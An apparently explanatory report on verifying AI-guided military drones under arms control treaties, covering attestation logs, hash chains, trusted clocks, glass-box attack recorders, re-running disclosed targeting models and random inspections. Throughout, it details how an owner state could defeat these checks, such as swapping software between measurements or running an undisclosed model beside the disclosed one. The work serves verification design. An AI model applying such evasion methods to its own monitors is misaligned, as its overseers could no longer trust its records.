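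But anyone can compute a hash, so an owner state that changes record 412 can also recalculate the rest of the chain. The chain helps only if the latest value is stored where the owner cannot change it, either in protected hardware or with the verifier. A drone that visits its base every week could release its current chain value each time. The owner could then no longer rewrite the weeks already covered, even if it later extracted the key. It could still hand over the first 500 records with an old chain value and claim that there were no more. To prevent this, an inspector collecting the records can send the device a challenge number and have it sign that number together with the current chain value and counter.

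A hash tree does the same job but lets the owner state show fewer records. The device hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one root hash remains. To prove that a record belongs to a log of 720, the owner state reveals that record and about ten hashes. It could commit to the month's log by handing over the signed root, and the verifier would then choose 20 records to see. If 5% of the records showed the wrong software, the verifier would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of them. The owner state would keep the other 700 records private, including much of what they show about when the drone was switched on.

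### Why the clock has to be trustworthy

A counter and a chain prove the order of the records but not when the device made them. Carpent and colleagues describe what malware could do if it were able to set the clock:

1. The malware arrives at 10:10 and is still there when the device measures itself at 11:00.
2. It deletes the 11:00 record, sets the clock back to 10:10 and leaves.
3. The clock reaches 11:00 again, and the device records a clean measurement.
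4. The malware returns and sets the clock to the correct time.

ERASMUS prevents this with a clock that software can read but not change. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (Frolikov, Prapty and Kim, 2025) notes that a suitable clock chip now costs less than 60 US cents. Such a chip keeps good time, but it isn't built to resist physical tampering by its owner.

That owner can hide a gap in the log without setting the clock. Suppose technicians stop the clock for six hours, fly the drone with undisclosed software, restore the disclosed model, and then run the clock 25% too fast for the next 24 hours. The clock is then correct again, and the log contains 30 evenly spaced hourly records for the 30 hours, with the counter and the chain both in order.

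Outside events can narrow the period in which a record could have been made. A broadcast identifier in the record gives the earliest time the device could have made it, and a chain value that the verifier has already received gives the latest. A drone could get both kinds of evidence every day at its base, but under radio silence it can at best receive the broadcasts, so the verifier depends on the drone's clock for the length of the mission.

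### Swapping software between measurements

Even with a perfect clock and an unbroken chain, the log records the system's state only at the moments of measurement. A drone that measures itself on the hour could run the disclosed model at 10:00, an undisclosed one from 10:05 to 10:55, and the disclosed one again at 11:00. Both records would be correct, but neither would show the undisclosed model. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. Carpent and colleagues give an example in which malware enters and leaves between two measurements and is never detected.

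The proposed defence is to measure at irregular intervals. After each measurement, the device feeds the time and its secret key into a random number generator and uses the result to choose the next interval, between a lower limit L and an upper limit U. It must also hide the timer, since anyone who can read it knows when the next measurement will happen.

With L at 10 minutes and U at 110, the average interval is still an hour. Suppose the owner state loads the undisclosed model just after a measurement and needs it for 50 minutes. It escapes if the next interval is longer than that:

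(110 − 50) / (110 − 10) = 60%

Ten such swaps would all escape detection only 0.6% of the time, so irregular timing is much better at catching repeated swaps than a single one. A swap that takes less than ten minutes always escapes if the owner can tell when a measurement has just ended, possibly from the drone's power use. Setting L close to zero removes this safe period, but the drone may then occasionally have to measure itself twice in quick succession.

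Measuring more often also helps, up to a point. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, argue that repeated self-measurement never closes the gap, and that trying to do so could leave the device too little processing time for its real work. Their alternative, RATA, adds a small circuit that detects any change to the program memory and stores the time of the latest one in a protected place, and the device then signs that time. A verifier who receives "last changed on 3 March at 14:02" learns that the program memory has not changed since, even between measurements. The device also hashes a 32-byte value instead of its whole memory, so the pause becomes very short.

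For a drone, this would be a big improvement on hourly snapshots. But RATA's prototype protects a microcontroller that has about 64 KB of memory and runs its program directly from where it is stored. A computer running a large AI model typically copies the weights from storage into working memory at every start, so the recorded time of the latest change would usually be the time of the latest start. A designer would have to extend the circuit to cover the storage, the copying and the working memory. RATA also has a version without a clock, but it relies on authenticated requests from the verifier, which an isolated drone doesn't receive.

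### When the owner is the one cheating

Like most attestation protocols, ERASMUS assumes an attacker who can control the device's ordinary software but cannot tamper with its hardware, whereas a state that owns the device can do both.

| Attempt | Malware without physical access | Owner state with the device in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Write a false record | Fails, because the malware cannot read the key | Works if the owner has copied or extracted the key |
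| Alter or reorder records | The verifier detects it | The verifier detects it, unless the owner has the key and the chain value is still under its control |
| Delete records | The verifier treats the gap as a sign of infection | The verifier sees the gap, but the owner can blame a flat battery or battle damage |
| Tamper with the clock | Fails, because software cannot change it | May work, by stopping it or changing its speed |
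| Swap software between measurements | Works if the malware leaves in time | Works, and the owner can choose when to do it |
| Fly the drone with a second, unmeasured computer | Out of reach | Works, unless someone inspects the wiring |

The hash still identifies the software that was present when the device measured it, and a chain value the verifier already holds still prevents the owner state from rewriting earlier records. Everything else depends on hardware that protects its key and clock from the owner state.

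Deletion is the most awkward case because a gap in the records means something different to a foreign verifier than to a factory owner. Carpent and colleagues call missing or altered records "self-incriminating", which is fair for a factory sensor because its owner can take it out of service to be safe. A foreign verifier cannot treat every gap as a violation, just as it cannot treat every missed response as one. It could agree a limit in advance, such as 2% of records missing across the fleet, but an owner state could then plan to cheat within the limit. If 340 drones measured themselves hourly for a month, a 2% limit would allow almost 4,900 missing records.

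The shared key also has to be replaced. A message authentication code works only if the verifier holds the same secret as the device, so anyone who can check a record can also forge one. If the rival held the key, it could produce a false record showing that a drone ran forbidden software, and the owner state could dismiss a true record as a forgery. No third country could tell which of them was lying. Digital signatures avoid this because the rival would hold only the public key. Carpent and colleagues mention signatures as an option that would require more computation and have "no real impact on security". That is true when one owner monitors its own sensors, but signatures are essential between rivals. Using them doesn't settle who makes and guards the private key.

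Signatures also break the scheme for irregular timing, because the verifier no longer has the key that generated the schedule in ERASMUS and so can't work out when measurements were due. One fix is for the device to pick a separate random seed for each month and give the verifier a commitment to it at the start. The device reveals the seed at collection, and the verifier recalculates the schedule and looks for gaps.

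### Groups of drones

Militaries increasingly use drones in groups, and researchers have spent more than a decade on ways to attest many devices together. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin et al., 2024) compares 40 such protocols. Most work only when someone sends a request, and only seven let the devices start attestation on their own. Nearly all of the 40 measure stored programs rather than running behaviour.

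When a verifier checks a group of devices, there can be a gap between measuring one device and the next, in addition to the gap between successive measurements of the same device. Frolikov and colleagues give the example of a verifier that finds device A clean and checks device B a little later. Malware has infected A in the meantime, but the verifier concludes that both are clean. Their system, TRAIN, has all the devices measure themselves at the same moment. This would make cheating an arms control verifier less convenient, because technicians hiding undisclosed software on 340 drones would have to restore all of them by the same minute instead of one at a time.

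A commander would not want every device in a group to pause for measurement at once, because the group could not operate during the pause and an enemy who knew the schedule could attack then. Carpent and colleagues therefore suggest staggering the measurements so that only a fraction of the group is busy at any time. TRAIN shortens the pause by building on RATA or a similar design. It avoids hashing the full program, which takes about 450 milliseconds for just 4 KB on an 8 MHz chip. But it needs a network path between the verifier and every device throughout the check, and it does not address jamming or physical attacks.

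Some protocols need no outside verifier. *SAFEd* (Visintin, Conti and Toffalini, 2019) describes a system in which devices check one another and spread copies of the expected measurements around the network. The system recovered up to 99.9% of lost reference data after faults or attacks. This suits a group of drones that is out of contact, but it would not convince a rival, because the same state owns every drone. If that state can corrupt one trusted chip, it can also corrupt the chips that check it.

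Spreading records around a group can still help preserve them. If each drone carries copies of its neighbours' signed logs, one that returns can deliver the logs of several that did not. The original drones signed the logs, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the carrier. Neighbours can also notice tampering. In a scheme called DARPA, unrelated to the Pentagon agency of that name, devices regularly signal their presence to one another. The scheme assumes that an attacker has to take a device away for some time to alter its hardware. However, an owner state routinely takes drones away for maintenance, so an absence alone wouldn't show tampering.

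None of this has yet become standard practice for drones. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) lists a proposed protocol for drone swarms alongside several designed for other networks. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) still lists lightweight attestation for drone fleets as a direction for future research. The newest work also keeps the usual assumption that the owner is trusted. Hsu and colleagues' 2026 scheme for large groups of devices is designed to protect the owner from a cloud company, and it assumes that everyone trusts the owner.

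### Recording what the software does

A correct hash shows which program a device has stored, but an attacker can still make that program run its own instructions in the wrong order, for example to skip a safety check. The attacker does this by corrupting the addresses that determine which instruction runs next. The hash stays the same because the stored software doesn't change. Control-flow attestation records the jumps a program makes while it runs, so a verifier can see whether it took a permitted path.

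The record can be a single hash or a full log. Caulfield, Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *SpecCFA*, explain that early systems compressed the program's whole path into one hash, which is easy to store but leaves the verifier to work out which path produced it. The number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of jumps, so this works only for small programs. A full log shows the path directly but grows quickly. A program that made a million recorded jumps a second, at 8 bytes each, would produce about 29 GB of log in an hour. *SpecCFA* replaces common sequences of jumps with short symbols, which made the log about ten times smaller in several of its tests.

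Systems that guarantee delivery of the log have a worse problem when they are out of contact. *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (Lengert, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2026) splits the device's log memory into two parts, so the device can keep running and log to one part while it sends the other. Earlier designs stopped after every report until the verifier approved it. But if both parts fill up and no answer comes, the device still has to stop and wait. A drone under radio silence would reach that point in flight. To keep operating, it would have to store the whole log for later and give up guaranteed delivery.

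Recording now requires fewer resources. *RunPBA* (2025) uses features of off-the-shelf microcontrollers instead of custom hardware. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (Joia Neto, Chinea Perez and colleagues, 2026) deals with the more powerful processors found in phones, where current attestation ends once a program has loaded. The team's system keeps a protected log inside the running program and adds it to a hash chain each time 1 MB fills up. It ran 30 to 55 times faster than logging through a separate process. No commercial device yet has the processor feature it requires, so the team tested it in an emulator and estimated its speed on an ordinary chip. The system also assumes that the operating system can be trusted once the platform has passed its own check, but on a military drone the owner state supplies the operating system.

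Control flow is a poor guide to what an AI model decides. A typical image-recognition network carries out almost the same sequence of operations for an image of a tank as for one of a school bus, but the numbers it computes differ. A log of jumps could show that the targeting program ran and that nobody skipped the step asking for human approval, but not why the model marked a particular target. *SoK* (2024), a survey of run-time integrity, also covers data-flow attestation, which checks the data a program uses and comes closer to what a verifier would want to know.

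Proof of execution instead ties a particular output to the program that produced it. The device runs a chosen function, then signs the function's code, its output and the verifier's challenge number together. Early versions had the same pausing problem, because the function had to run without interruption. *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) removes that requirement. Its system lets urgent tasks interrupt the function, checks that they do not interfere with the function's data, and reports where each interruption occurred and how long it lasted. For a drone out of contact, a counter or timestamp would have to replace the challenge number. Size is a larger obstacle, because the system targets chips with a few dozen kilobytes of memory, and a model with a billion one-byte weights is more than ten thousand times bigger.

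## Can records made in the field show who or what decided to fire?

A self-measurement log shows what software a drone held, even if the drone never fired. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed keeping records of attacks instead, so that a treaty body could check whether a person had ordered a particular attack. They wrote *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which wants a treaty against autonomous weapons. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud (2014) argues that this should change what a treaty demands. States may be unable to verify a ban on autonomous weapons as such, but able to verify a rule that a person must decide on each use of force.

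The scheme is still a sketch. Altmann, who restated it in 2024, calls for engineers to build and test its parts in simulation and for a systematic study of how states might cheat.

### How the glass box works

The owner state keeps the full record of each attack. A recorder called a glass box stores only the time and a hash of that record. The name is a play on "black box", because both sides know what hardware and software is inside. One glass box is at the control station and another is on the weapon.

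1. The console saves what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. When the operator orders the attack, the console hashes the data leading up to the order. Its glass box stores the hash with the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call this pair a use of force identifier.
3. The weapon's glass box detects the shot and stores the time with a hash of the weapon's own data.
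4. The console sends its identifier to the weapon, whose glass box stores a copy.
5. Inspectors visit periodically, copy the contents of both glass boxes and check that the boxes still work.
6. Later, the treaty body picks some attacks, at random or because it has doubts, and asks for the original records. It hashes each one and compares the result with the stored hash.

Altmann suggests a delay of months, probably not much more than a year, so that the records no longer matter to the fighting. He expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks.

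Here is one invented attack, on 9 May:

- At 14:03:07.2 the operator orders the attack. The console's glass box stores this time and a hash that begins a41f.
- At 14:03:08.1 the missile leaves the drone. The weapon's glass box stores this time and a hash that begins 7c09.
- At 14:03:08.6 the console's identifier reaches the weapon, and the glass box there stores it.
- On 2 June inspectors copy both boxes.
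- On 10 November the treaty body asks for the two original records, hashes them and compares the results with the stored values.

The console's time must come before the weapon's because an order can't cause a shot that has already happened. If the weapon had fired at 14:03:05, the order at 14:03:07 would have been an approval after the fact. The weapon's copy of the identifier shows that this weapon was in contact with this console.

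The two clocks therefore have to agree closely. The gap in the example is only 0.9 seconds, but a clock that gains two parts in a million is about five seconds fast after 30 days. The records could then show the events of an honest attack in the wrong sequence. The console and weapon could synchronize their clocks before every mission. Gubrud and Altmann propose that the console send the identifier just after the attack, but it could instead send it with the order to fire. The weapon's glass box would then record the identifier's arrival and the shot on the same clock, so their sequence would be clear even if that clock was wrong.

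| State of the records | What the treaty body finds | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Both hashes match and the times are in order | The records are unchanged, and the console logged an order 0.9 seconds before the shot |
| One video frame altered | The console hash does not match | The record has changed since 9 May, through tampering or a damaged disk |
| Original missing | A hash and a time with no record to check | An attack took place at 14:03, but nothing shows who controlled it |
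| No console entry | A shot with no order before it | The weapon fired by itself, or took orders from an unregistered console, or a recorder failed |
| No entry in either box | Nothing | Only outside evidence can reveal the attack |

A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the record since the glass box stored the hash, but not that the record was true. An owner state could film an officer pressing buttons while a computer chose the targets. It would have to stage this during the attack, but it controls the console and could prepare. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave an order.

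Only the owner state also has access to the glass boxes between inspections. *Hearsay* (2026), a study of the records that AI agents keep, counts a hash chain as independently checkable only if it has a second writer or an outside anchor. In the glass box scheme the inspectors' copy is the anchor, so an entry from 9 May depends on the box's resistance to tampering until the inspectors take their copy on 2 June. Altmann mentions a national server from which the treaty body could download the hashes more often, but that would open another channel out of the military network.

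### Weapons destroyed in the attack

Many attack drones explode on their targets and destroy any recorder they carry. Altmann proposes that these drones send their data to the control station just before the attack, and that the station compute and store both hashes. He says the rules for such weapons are among the parts that still need work.

This version omits the separate recorder on the weapon, so all the evidence comes from one place under the owner's control. It also needs a working radio link in the final seconds, when jamming is likely. AI guidance is most useful to a drone that has lost its link, so the attacks in which the AI's decision matters most are also the most likely to go unrecorded.

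Sending only a 32-byte hash in a short burst would not help, because the original record would be lost with the drone and the treaty body would have nothing to compare the hash with. Another drone could save a copy of the full record if it was in range and came home. Otherwise the owner state can show at most which model the lost drone carried at launch.

### Proving that a disclosed AI made the decision

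Gubrud and Altmann designed the glass box to prove human control, for a treaty that would forbid machines to choose targets. An owner state that has disclosed an AI procedure needs to prove something close to the opposite, namely that the disclosed model chose the target, and not a person or some other model. The record would need five more items:

- M, the measurement at that moment
- x, the exact input that the model received
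- s, the random seed and anything else that affected the result
- y, the model's output, such as a target's position and the model's confidence
- a, the command that the weapon then carried out

The glass box would store the time together with

h = H(r ‖ M ‖ x ‖ s ‖ y ‖ a)

where r is a fresh salt. This commitment would stop the owner state from later pairing the output with a different image.

The input takes up most of the space in the record. An uncompressed colour frame of 640 by 640 pixels is about 1.2 MB, so five seconds of video at 30 frames a second is about 184 MB. If the model tracks objects throughout a flight, the record has to start at take-off.

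The verifier would then run the disclosed model on x again and compare the result with y. But the same model can give slightly different results on different chips. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which a chip adds them affects the total. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives a short calculation that comes to 0 on one Nvidia chip and 0.0020 on another. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large language model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely next word, and still produced 80 different answers.

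One solution is to remove the variation. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that fixes the exact versions of the chip's software and switches off every feature that could change the order of operations. Repeating the same calculation then gives identical bytes, so the verifier can simply compare the two results. Badash and colleagues leave the original program unchanged and imitate the chip in software. Running on an ordinary processor, their software reproduced the matrix multiplications of three families of Nvidia chips, bit for bit, in every test. The verifier only needs to know which chip made the original calculation. One of the three families, Ampere, includes the Jetson Orin, a small computer. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) reports that Ukrainian specialists found one in a downed Shahed attack drone. Someone would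 still have to test the method on the Orin itself and extend it to the model's other operations.

The verifier could instead accept small differences. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) counts a second result y′ as a match if

distance(y, y′) ≤ τ

The parties fix the distance measure and the tolerance τ when they commit to the record. Otherwise an owner state that failed the check could argue for a looser tolerance. Karvonen and colleagues found that when two runs shared a random seed, more than 98% of the words and word fragments matched exactly. Their test needed at most 300 words and word fragments to reliably detect that someone had substituted a cruder, compressed copy of the model.

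Those experiments used language models, whose long outputs give many points to compare, but a targeting model may produce only one number that matters. Suppose the disclosed rule allows firing at a confidence of 0.90 or more, the record shows 0.9002 and the second run gives 0.8997. The difference is tiny, but the rule would not have allowed firing on the second result. A single case like this can't show whether the record was altered. If one attack in a thousand was this close to the threshold, rounding would be a reasonable explanation, but one in five would look like tampering.

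Even an exact match proves only that the disclosed model gives this output for this input. Checks that compare a model's internal values have a similar weakness, according to Karvonen and colleagues, because a dishonest provider can write any text and compute the values afterwards. An owner state could let an undisclosed model choose targets while the disclosed one ran beside it. Whenever the two disagreed, the state could feed the disclosed model a stored picture of a tank, and the record would pass the check.

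To close this gap, the camera would have to sign its frames and the chip would have to sign the result. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes certificates in which a chip confirms that a specific model produced a specific output from specific inputs, and notes that a limited version already exists. The verifier would then depend on the keys in the camera and the chip. It would also need to know that the weapon did what the output specified. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a design for auditing civilian AI agents, lists as a threat that the executed action may differ from the approved one. On a drone, the weapon's glass box should record what the weapon did so that it can be compared with the signed output.

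### What the stored times give away

A thief who broke into the treaty body's database could read the times it contains and see which registered weapons and consoles they are linked to. Gubrud and Altmann write that the thief would find "only strings of gibberish", but this is true only of the hashes. The thief could not work out the video from its hash, because nobody can guess several seconds of video.

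Suppose the list records 1,240 attacks for one month, 700 of them in three days. A rival who saw it would learn when an offensive began and ended, at what hours the drones attack, and how many consoles were busy at once. If each entry meant one missile and the rival believed the owner had started with 2,000, the rival could estimate that 760 were left. A rival whose own troops were hit at 14:03 on 9 May could find the matching entry, identify the console and follow it through the rest of the list. With monthly collection, this information is old by the time the owner hands it over. Frequent downloads from a national server would make it much more useful to an enemy.

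The owner state could hide the pattern of firing by having each glass box issue a salted commitment every minute, whether or not the weapon fired. Each weapon would produce 43,200 commitments a month, or about 1.4 MB of data, and a fleet of 340 drones would produce about 470 MB. The stream would look the same in peace and war. If the treaty body asked about 14:03 on 9 May, the owner state would open the commitments for that minute, including those that recorded "no shot".

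But the treaty body could then no longer draw a random sample of attacks, because it would have to open about 12,000 commitments to find a single shot among 1,240 spread over 14.7 million minutes. It would have to rely on challenging attacks it already knew about, so hiding the tempo of operations would also hide unreported attacks.

The original records are more sensitive than the hashes. Waiting a year to share them protects the plan of an operation, but the video would still show how well the drone's camera sees, which the owner state may keep secret for much longer. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that the owners of AI chips could keep logs on site and release them only after an incident. An owner state would probably prefer that to random checks. Altmann expects states to give the original records to the treaty body to demonstrate their compliance,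 and leaves open whether they would also show them to the world or their own publics.

### Attacks that never reach the record

Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon. A state could still keep a secret drone with no glass box, or disconnect the box on a registered one. The box can also miss a shot if it relies on a signal from the weapon's software, because the owner state controls that software. A box that directly senses the release of a missile or the recoil of a gun is safer. Hashing exposes changes to a record but can't reveal an attack that was never recorded.

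The best way to detect unlogged attacks is to use reports from the side under attack, which knows when and where it was hit. If its troops report 50 drone strikes and the treaty body holds entries for 46, the owner state has to explain the other four. Some may turn out to be artillery strikes or to have the wrong time. This check works poorly when the people attacked cannot report it.

Blanket approval is a subtler problem, because the record can be complete and true. An operator might approve a group of 40 targets with one command and leave the software to carry out the attacks. Gubrud and Altmann ask whether an operator facing a single group could "just say 'Go'". They would require one deliberate action to select a target, at least when there is any ambiguity, and another to attack it. The commander would also need enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on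 the machine's assessment.

The stored times help here because they show how quickly someone approved attacks. A person who approves 40 in a minute spends an average of 1.5 seconds on each. Altmann adds two outward signs: reactions that seem too fast for a person, and swarms that split into more independent groups than a plausible number of operators could control. A careful cheat could defeat the timing tests by programming the weapons to wait a few seconds.

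If the owner state has disclosed an AI procedure, that procedure may allow one approval to cover 40 targets. An officer would then violate it by attacking a target that the model had rejected, which the verifier could detect by comparing the model's output y with the action a.

### The exchange of missile test data

The United States and Russia have exchanged records of their weapons in operation, but only from tests. These records were telemetry, the data a missile broadcasts during a test flight, such as its acceleration and when its stages separate. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2010) explains that the other side could use telemetry to estimate how much weight a missile can carry and how many warheads it can release. START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, limited both, so it banned encrypting or jamming telemetry on almost all tests.

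Under the treaty's *Protocol on Telemetric Information*, the testing state had to hand over tapes within 65 days of every flight test, with the information needed to read them and a profile of the missile's acceleration. If a tape was incomplete, the receiving state could complain, and the testing state had 30 days to explain or supply a new copy. A state could encrypt data from retired types of missile and from at most two tests a year of one current type. Even then, it could encrypt only data from the front section after that section had separated.

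The receiving state could also record the broadcast with its own antennas and compare that recording with the tape. This gave it a second copy that did not come from the owner, which the glass box does not provide.

New START, in force from 2011, was much looser. Woolf reports that Russia resisted sharing telemetry because it was testing new missiles while the United States was testing old ones. The treaty no longer limited the weight missiles could carry, and the US defence secretary said his country did not need Russian telemetry to verify compliance. The two states agreed to exchange telemetry on no more than five launches each a year. The Bilateral Consultative Commission, which ran the treaty, set the number at one for every year from 2012 to 2019.

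The owner also had considerable influence over which launch's data it shared. Under the annex that the US Department of Defense publishes, a state had to leave a launch's data unencrypted only if it intended to offer that data, and could hide everything from its other launches. Data from the re-entry vehicles, which carry the warheads, was excluded. The Daily Signal, a conservative US outlet, predicted that Russia would share data from tests of ageing missiles and withhold data from tests of new ones.

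The treaty body should choose the sample of engagement records, and only after the owner state has committed to all of them. If 10 of 1,000 attacks broke the rules and the treaty body picked 50 at random, it would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of the 10. If the owner state picked the 50, it could leave out all 10.

The telemetry exchange also required both sides to agree every year. Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending New START and refused to meet, and the United States responded in June that it would not provide telemetry unilaterally (US State Department, 2023). The *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (US State Department, 2025) confirms that no exchange took place in 2024. The treaty has since expired (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*), and in late September the Kremlin was still complaining that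 talks on a replacement should already have started (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). If an owner state left a glass box treaty in the same way, the treaty body would have hashes but no originals to check against them.

### What a downed drone can show

Investigators can examine a recovered drone without its owner's permission. Kallenborn (2025) argues in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that the heavy losses of drones in Ukraine create an opportunity to verify how states use them. A wreck may contain flight logs, images and video, and its parts are evidence of whether the drone operated by itself. A drone with no means of receiving commands very probably did, and one without an AI chip probably did not. The presence of an AI chip is much weaker evidence, because a person may still have chosen the target.

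Wreckage from Russia's V2U drone is consistent with both autonomous and manual control. Ukrainian intelligence says the drone can search for and select targets by itself, using a computer built around the Jetson Orin (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). But UNITED24 Media reports that operators can also fly it by hand over a mobile phone network. Another Russian drone reportedly carried only a camera and a computer, which would be much stronger evidence of autonomy. That description, quoted by TechRadar, comes from the Ukrainian side, which has an interest in whether the drone is seen as autonomous.

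The drones that investigators recover are also an unusual sample, because a drone that succeeds usually destroys itself. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* describes a captured drone with automatic guidance for the last stage of its attack. Ukrainian forces obtained it because jamming brought it down before it had locked on to a target. A drone that fails this early contains no record of a decision to attack.

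Kallenborn warns that military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and that investigators lack the reference copies of software that they have for commercial drones. If the owner state had disclosed a reference value, and the drone's storage survived and was readable, the rival could hash the model in the wreck and compare the result with that value, without trusting any of the owner's hardware. The owner could reply that the rival had planted the files. That claim would be less credible if neutral observers were present when investigators opened the drone, or if the drone had signed a matching measurement before it was lost.

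A rival that captures a drone could also extract its signing key and use it to forge records of attacks that never happened. The two sides would need to agree in advance to disregard any record signed with that key after the drone's last confirmed contact with its owner, unless a glass box or another drone had already stored a copy of the record.

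## How much do periodic inspections prove about the time between visits?

A wreck shows what one drone carried on its last flight, and chance decides which drone that is. Inspectors who visit a base can choose among the drones still in service. Suppose a treaty lists all 340 of the owner state's drones by serial number and base. A visit might run like this:

1. The foreign verifier announces the visit and names the base. From then on, no drone may leave.
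2. The inspectors count the drones, check their serial numbers against the list and draw some at random, perhaps by rolling dice in front of both sides.
3. They open each chosen drone and look for processors, memory or wiring that the owner state has not declared.
4. They read out the software, weights and settings, hash them and compare the result with the reference value.
5. They collect the drone's self-measurement log.

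### Why a drone can't vouch for itself

The quickest way to read out a drone is to plug in a laptop and request a hash of the drone's memory. However, the drone's own software computes that hash, and software that the owner state has altered can return the reference value, which both sides know. Including a challenge number in the request forces the drone to compute a new answer, but it may not compute that answer from the software it flies with. *Attestation Waves* (2021) describes three ways to cheat. The device can compute the answer from a stored clean copy of the expected software, forward the challenge to a clean device elsewhere, or move the altered code to a part of memory that the calculation doesn't cover. None of these would be difficult for a state. For example, a 64 GB storage chip has room for both a clean and an altered copy of an 8 GB model.

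A protected measuring chip would prevent some of this, but the owner state has had the chip for years. Inspectors at the base can instead test the memory directly in several ways.

In a direct readout, the inspectors switch the drone off and connect their own reader to its storage chip, so none of the drone's software runs. At 200 MB a second, copying 64 GB takes a little over five minutes. If the storage is encrypted, the reader gets only scrambled data, and the owner state has to hand over the key or let the drone decrypt the data.

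A timed checksum runs on the drone's own processor, but the verifier measures how long it takes. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) describes two early systems, SWATT and Pioneer, whose self-checking code reads memory in an unpredictable order against the clock. To hide altered code, a drone has to redirect some of those reads to a clean copy, which takes extra time. If an unaltered drone needs 10 seconds and redirecting adds 8%, the answer comes 0.8 seconds late. But these systems are largely heuristic, because nobody has proved how much extra work a clever attacker could hide. Banks and colleagues add that the systems assume the device gets no help from other devices and that nobody can speed up the calculation. The systems also require the verifier to be no more than one network hop away. An inspector standing beside the drone meets that condition, but an owner state could fit a faster processor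 than it declared and use the time it saves to hide the redirected reads.

Inspectors can also send the drone enough random data to fill its memory and then check that it has stored all of it. Random data can't be compressed, so there is no room left for anything else, and the inspectors can then install the disclosed files. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) traces this method to a 2010 proposal by Perito and Tsudik. In a 2011 version, the verifier sends only a short random number, from which the device generates the data to fill its memory. Until 2019, all software-based protocols of this kind assumed that the device could communicate only with the verifier during the test. At a base, a shielded room could provide that isolation.

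Finally, the inspectors can test what the model does. They could bring 200 images in a sealed envelope, run them through the drone's model and compare the outputs with those from their own copy of the model. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that the outputs can match bit for bit if the verifier knows the hardware and software.

| Method | What the owner state exposes | How it could still cheat |
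|---|---|---|
| Direct readout | Everything on the chip, including maps, mission files, radio keys and any settings it kept back | Keep the other model on a chip the inspectors don't find |
| Timed checksum | A checksum and the speed of the processor | Fit a faster processor, or get help from another device |
| Filling the memory | The size of the memory, but none of its old contents | Use hidden memory, or reinstall the other model afterwards |
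| Chosen inputs | Almost nothing, since the verifier can compute the right outputs from the disclosed files | Hold two models and use the disclosed one in the hangar |

Direct readout gives the best evidence but exposes the most information. The two states could build the reader together so that it displays only "match" or "no match", as an information barrier does when inspectors check a warhead. Filling the memory works well at the start of a treaty because it puts every drone in a known condition, but it is poorly suited to investigating a suspected violation because it destroys the evidence.

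### How many drones to check

Inspectors would rarely have time to examine every drone, and nuclear inspectors have never tried to examine every missile. The Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) gives each side's annual quota as 18 inspections, ten at sites with deployed weapons (Type One) and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones (Type Two).

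During a Type One visit, the inspectors picked one missile, counted its warheads, and compared the count with the number the host had declared for it. Woolf explains that the host could cover the warheads, but had to use a separate cover for each so that the inspectors could still count them. The inspectors could also read the serial numbers of the missiles at the site and check them against a shared database. The visits came at short notice, and the host didn't know which missile the inspectors would choose.

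Ten counts a year could not establish how many warheads Russia had, and nobody intended them to. The totals came from declarations and satellites. The inspections gave each side some chance of catching a false declaration, and that chance follows from a simple formula:

detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here p is the share of weapons that violate the rules and n is the number the inspectors check at random. If the owner state has altered 5% of a large fleet, 18 checks find at least one altered drone about 60% of the time:

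1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.60

With 59 checks the figure rises to about 95%. In a fleet of 340 the chances are slightly better, 61% and 96%, because inspectors don't check the same drone twice. New START allowed each side up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. If 5% of the missiles had carried extra warheads and inspectors had chosen ten a year at random from the whole force, they would have had about a 40% chance of finding one each year.

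The number of checks inspectors need depends mainly on the share of weapons that have been altered, and hardly at all on the size of the fleet. If 1% of a large fleet is altered, inspectors need 299 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered weapon. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) applies similar reasoning to data centre chips. If a violation takes 10,000 chips out of 2.5 billion, inspectors have to examine 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detecting it. If it takes 100,000 chips, they have to examine 58,000.

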